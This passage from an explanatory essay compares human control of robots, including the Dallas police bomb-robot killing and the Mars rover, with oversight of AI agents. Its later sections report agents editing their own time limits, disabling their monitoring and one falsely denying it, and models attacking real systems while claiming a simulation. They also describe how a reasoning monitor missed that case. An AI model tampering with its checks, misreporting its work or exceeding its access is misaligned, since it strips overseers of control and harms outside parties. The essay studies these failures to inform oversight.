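Jamming is a plausible reason to add autonomy, since a jammed radio link cuts off both the operator's video and controls. A robot that could finish a movement or drive back by itself would cope better than one that has to wait. The UK government gives other reasons for its drone trial, chiefly faster work and less danger to soldiers. A ground robot can also avoid jamming more simply by using the cable, which limits its range and may snag but leaves the operator in full control.

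### The Dallas case

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and then barricaded himself in a building. After negotiations failed, police sent in a Remotec F-5 bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge of about one pound, according to 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016). The explosion killed him. This was apparently the first time US police had killed someone with a robot.

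The police operated the machine remotely and chose its target, and the chief, David Brown, told CNN "I approved it" (The Washington Times, 2016). Responsibility, Shneiderman's main reason for wanting human control, was clear in this case.

The robot's place on the chart doesn't show whether the police used it well. A year earlier, police in San Jose had used a bomb-disposal robot to bring a phone and a pizza to a man who was threatening suicide on an overpass, according to Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter*. People controlled both robots but chose to use them differently.

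Brown argued that Johnson was determined to hurt more officers and that the police had no choice. James (2016) notes in *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* that some people praised the tactic as an innovative way to save officers' lives. Civil liberties advocates feared it would set a troubling precedent, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). Few police forces seem to have adopted the tactic. The headline of the Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023) described killer robots as not "very active".

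More than a year after the attack, a grand jury declined to charge the officers. That decision concerned criminal liability, not whether killing Johnson was the best choice. KUT's *Dallas officers who killed July 7 gunman face no charges* adds that the authorities had withheld the transcripts of the negotiations, which outsiders would need to judge whether the police had other options left.

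## How far the lesson carries over to AI agents

Shneiderman objected to software agents more than 20 years before he drew his two-axis chart. In 1997, an "agent" was a program that tried to infer what its user wanted and act on it. The blog post *Direct manipulation vs. intelligent agents* quotes him that year doubting that computers could work out people's intentions so easily or that vague requests would usually be effective. He preferred direct manipulation, in which people take quick, small steps whose effects they can see at once and reverse.

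Today, an AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal through many steps, with little or no human input between them. Agents can turn a loosely worded request into working software, so Shneiderman's doubt about vague requests has not held up well. His preference for small, reversible steps has held up better, because people who can see and undo each step keep control even when the software misinterprets a request.

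Shneiderman has changed his position only a little since then. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), a message to his online discussion group, he calls AI "just a tool (or a supertool)" and objects that the word "agent" makes computers seem human. He now accepts that users can start with a request in ordinary language, but he would add control panels with buttons, menus and sliders to show them what else they could ask for. ChatGPT, for instance, has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about.

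Such a panel helps people set a goal, which is one part of human control. It helps much less when an agent has been working for an hour and its user needs to know what it is doing and whether to stop it. Ryen White, a search researcher whose work Shneiderman discusses in the note, wrote to him that he was especially interested in questions of control now that AI can take on long-running tasks.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) disagree with Shneiderman that automation and human control can rise together. They hold that people cede control as a system becomes more autonomous, and they rank systems on five levels. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses a tool and how to use it, and at the fourth, it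 decides which steps to take and when to finish. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and they list the system alone as being in control. They would stop short of that level and build semi-autonomous systems.

This is another one-dimensional scale, and Shneiderman could reply, as he usually does, that a person who no longer chooses the next step can keep other powers, as JPL's planners do whenever Perseverance steers itself. But that reply works only if people really have those powers. An agent that writes its own code can do things that nobody listed in advance, so human control depends largely on whether the agent's limits hold and whether anyone can check its work.

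### The rover's advantages, one by one

JPL's planners have time to review each drive before it starts, but agents work faster than people can check, and the tasks they can complete are getting longer. The evaluation group METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour task is more than three working days of a person's output, and an agent with that time horizon would get it right only about half the time.

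Even a small task can leave a long record. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents worked together to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read a 7,230-word log.

Developers can restore some of the time for review, because an agent can usually wait. They can make it submit a plan for approval, or pause at set points so that a person can review related changes together. The rover is slow because of its hardware and its distance from Earth, whereas an agent's owner has to choose to give up some of the speed that made it attractive.

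Whether an agent can stop safely also depends partly on its design. Anyone can halt an agent, but it may already have sent an email or deleted a file, and a half-finished change to a database can be worse than either a finished one or none. Backups help, as does having the agent work on a copy, but neither can undo a sent email. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a larger-scale stop, in which the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests, monitoring of whole runs, and more visibility and control for users. This resembles what JPL does after a fault, except that people had to notice the failures first, while a rover usually stops itself.

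Limited commands are the easiest of the rover's advantages to copy. Perseverance accepts only commands in its dictionary, and an agent's owner can restrict the folders it can open, the services it can reach and the money it can spend. But people loosen these restrictions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a standing rule that let it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypassed permission prompts altogether.

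Permissions matter more for agents than for rovers because agents, like bomb-disposal robots, can have adversaries. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent might follow. Anthropic paid an outside company to try 72 such attacks, ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models when an automatic check reviewed the models' actions, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against an OpenAI model with a similar check. These results may not hold against real attackers, who can keep changing their methods, as bomb makers do.

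A tested simulation is much harder to provide for an AI agent than for a rover. In JPL's simulations, the main uncertainty is the terrain. An agent may take different steps each time it receives the same request, and no simulator fully reproduces the websites and people it deals with. Developers test agents in closed environments, but these tests can miss a lot, as OpenAI's long-running model shows.

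Shneiderman's exception for rapid action is also of limited help with AI agents, because it depends on extensive testing. An airbag has one job, and engineers can test it in as many crashes as they need. An agent that only sorts invoices could perhaps qualify for the same exception, but a general agent that acts too fast for anyone to review has no comparable test record.

Dozens of people support a rover, while an agent often has a single user, who may not be an expert. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. Better software can help these users, but it can't give each of them a team of specialists. Few companies would pay for such a team, since much of the appeal of agents is that one person can run several.

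### How many agents one person can oversee

Researchers who study human-robot interaction have a measure for this, called fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed it in 2003 to estimate how many robots one person can attend to at once. A common version of the formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it ready to work alone again. A bomb-disposal robot under manual control has a neglect time near zero, so its fan-out, the number of such machines one person can operate, is about 1. The fan-out formula fits the rover badly because it assumes one person operates many machines, but the rover has many operators.

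Suppose an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of review. Its fan-out is (30 + 5) / 5 = 7, so one person could keep seven agents busy. Fan-out falls to 2 if the reviewer spends 30 minutes checking the work, and rises to 181 if the reviewer glances at the result and approves it in 10 seconds.

Nobody controls 181 agents by spending 10 seconds on each. The person no longer finds out what the agents did, so human control has fallen while the fan-out has risen. In Olsen and Goodrich's terms, the 10 seconds would count as interaction time only if they were enough to keep the agent's work acceptable. We therefore learn little from a high fan-out unless we also know how good the review is.

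Even the figure of seven is optimistic. It holds only if the agents finish one after another and never need help at the same moment. It also leaves out the time lost in switching between tasks, which Rea and Seo noted for robot operators. If getting back into each task takes another five minutes, the figure drops to four.

### What people do when they oversee agents

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

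The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect from Endsley's research on people who monitor reliable machines.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. It brings the user back in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and users can add rules about what it must never allow. It resembles the interlocks Shneiderman recommends, though an AI model's judgment is much less predictable than a gauge on a plane's landing gear. For this kind of decision, the check seems to be a better safeguard than a person. But as with Shneiderman's advanced pain pump, some control passes from the user to someone else, here the company that builds the check.

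People examine an agent's plans more closely than its individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, and they don't prove that users would spot a dangerous plan. But they suggest that an agent's owner should follow the example of JPL, where people debate the rover's route for the day and leave each wheel movement to software.

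Experienced users seem to move toward supervisory control on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps than newer users but interrupted the agent more often. Automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. This is more encouraging than the prompt data, but an interruption shows only that someone was watching, and they may still have missed important problems.

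Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The scientists found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had worked, and described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

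These scientists knew the right answer in advance, and evaluating agents was their job. Ordinary users have neither advantage. The scientists also had some quick ways to spot errors. When an agent analyzed how flies walk, the lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, an earlier step had gone wrong. This check takes seconds and is probably more useful than a complete log that nobody reads, but the plot can still look normal when labels are off by a single video frame.

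Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's work all day get tired and stop reading closely, and over the years they may lose the skills they need to judge it. Mitchell and her co-authors add a step missing from Endsley's account. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, making later agents harder to check. This is plausible, but they present it as a potential loop and do not show that it has happened. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own reports.

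Their remedies include regular breaks, practice without AI, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's study in effect ran that last test, and most of the testers failed it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes on a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, similarly leave routine work such as data entry to the machine and reserve high-risk decisions for people. Sorting decisions by risk makes sense. Relaxing approval as reliability improves is more problematic because of Endsley's automation conundrum, in which more reliable automation leaves the people supervising it less able to notice a failure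 and take over. An organization that relaxes approval should therefore keep testing its reviewers as well as its agents.

### Agents that weaken their own supervision

Perseverance cannot raise its own limit on wheel slip, but an agent that can edit code may be able to change the limits that people set for it. Passi and Singh write that the company Sakana AI set time limits on experiments run by its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

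The most important difference between rovers and agents is that agents can tamper with the controls placed on them. The ways to restore control described so far, such as permissions, logs and approvals, depend on the agent leaving them alone. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing coding work had weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

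The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation yet. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents were too determined to finish the job, but it had not settled whether the models instead had a tendency to evade monitoring. The benign explanation is believable, since the agents had ordinary tasks and apparently nothing to gain. Either way, the people in charge could see less of what the agents were doing. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions might be enough for an overeager agent but not for one that tends to avoid being watched.

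The obvious precaution is to deny the agent permission to change the monitor or its records. OpenAI says it is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable. The false denial is also a reason not to rely on an agent's account of its work when a separate log is available.

A separate log would not have solved the problem that Anthropic described in September 2026. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic at first believed that the models had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. After a closer look, it concluded that they had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

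One model eventually realized that it was on the real internet and stopped. Another recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A monitor that Anthropic later tested on this case would have missed it, because the monitor read the model's reasoning and also concluded that this was a simulation. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

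Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. So people made the original mistake, and a rover team can make similar ones. But a rover stops when its sensors show too much tilt, rather than reasoning its way past the warning.

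The incidents also make simulation less useful as a safeguard. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true in the replica, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for the real internet.
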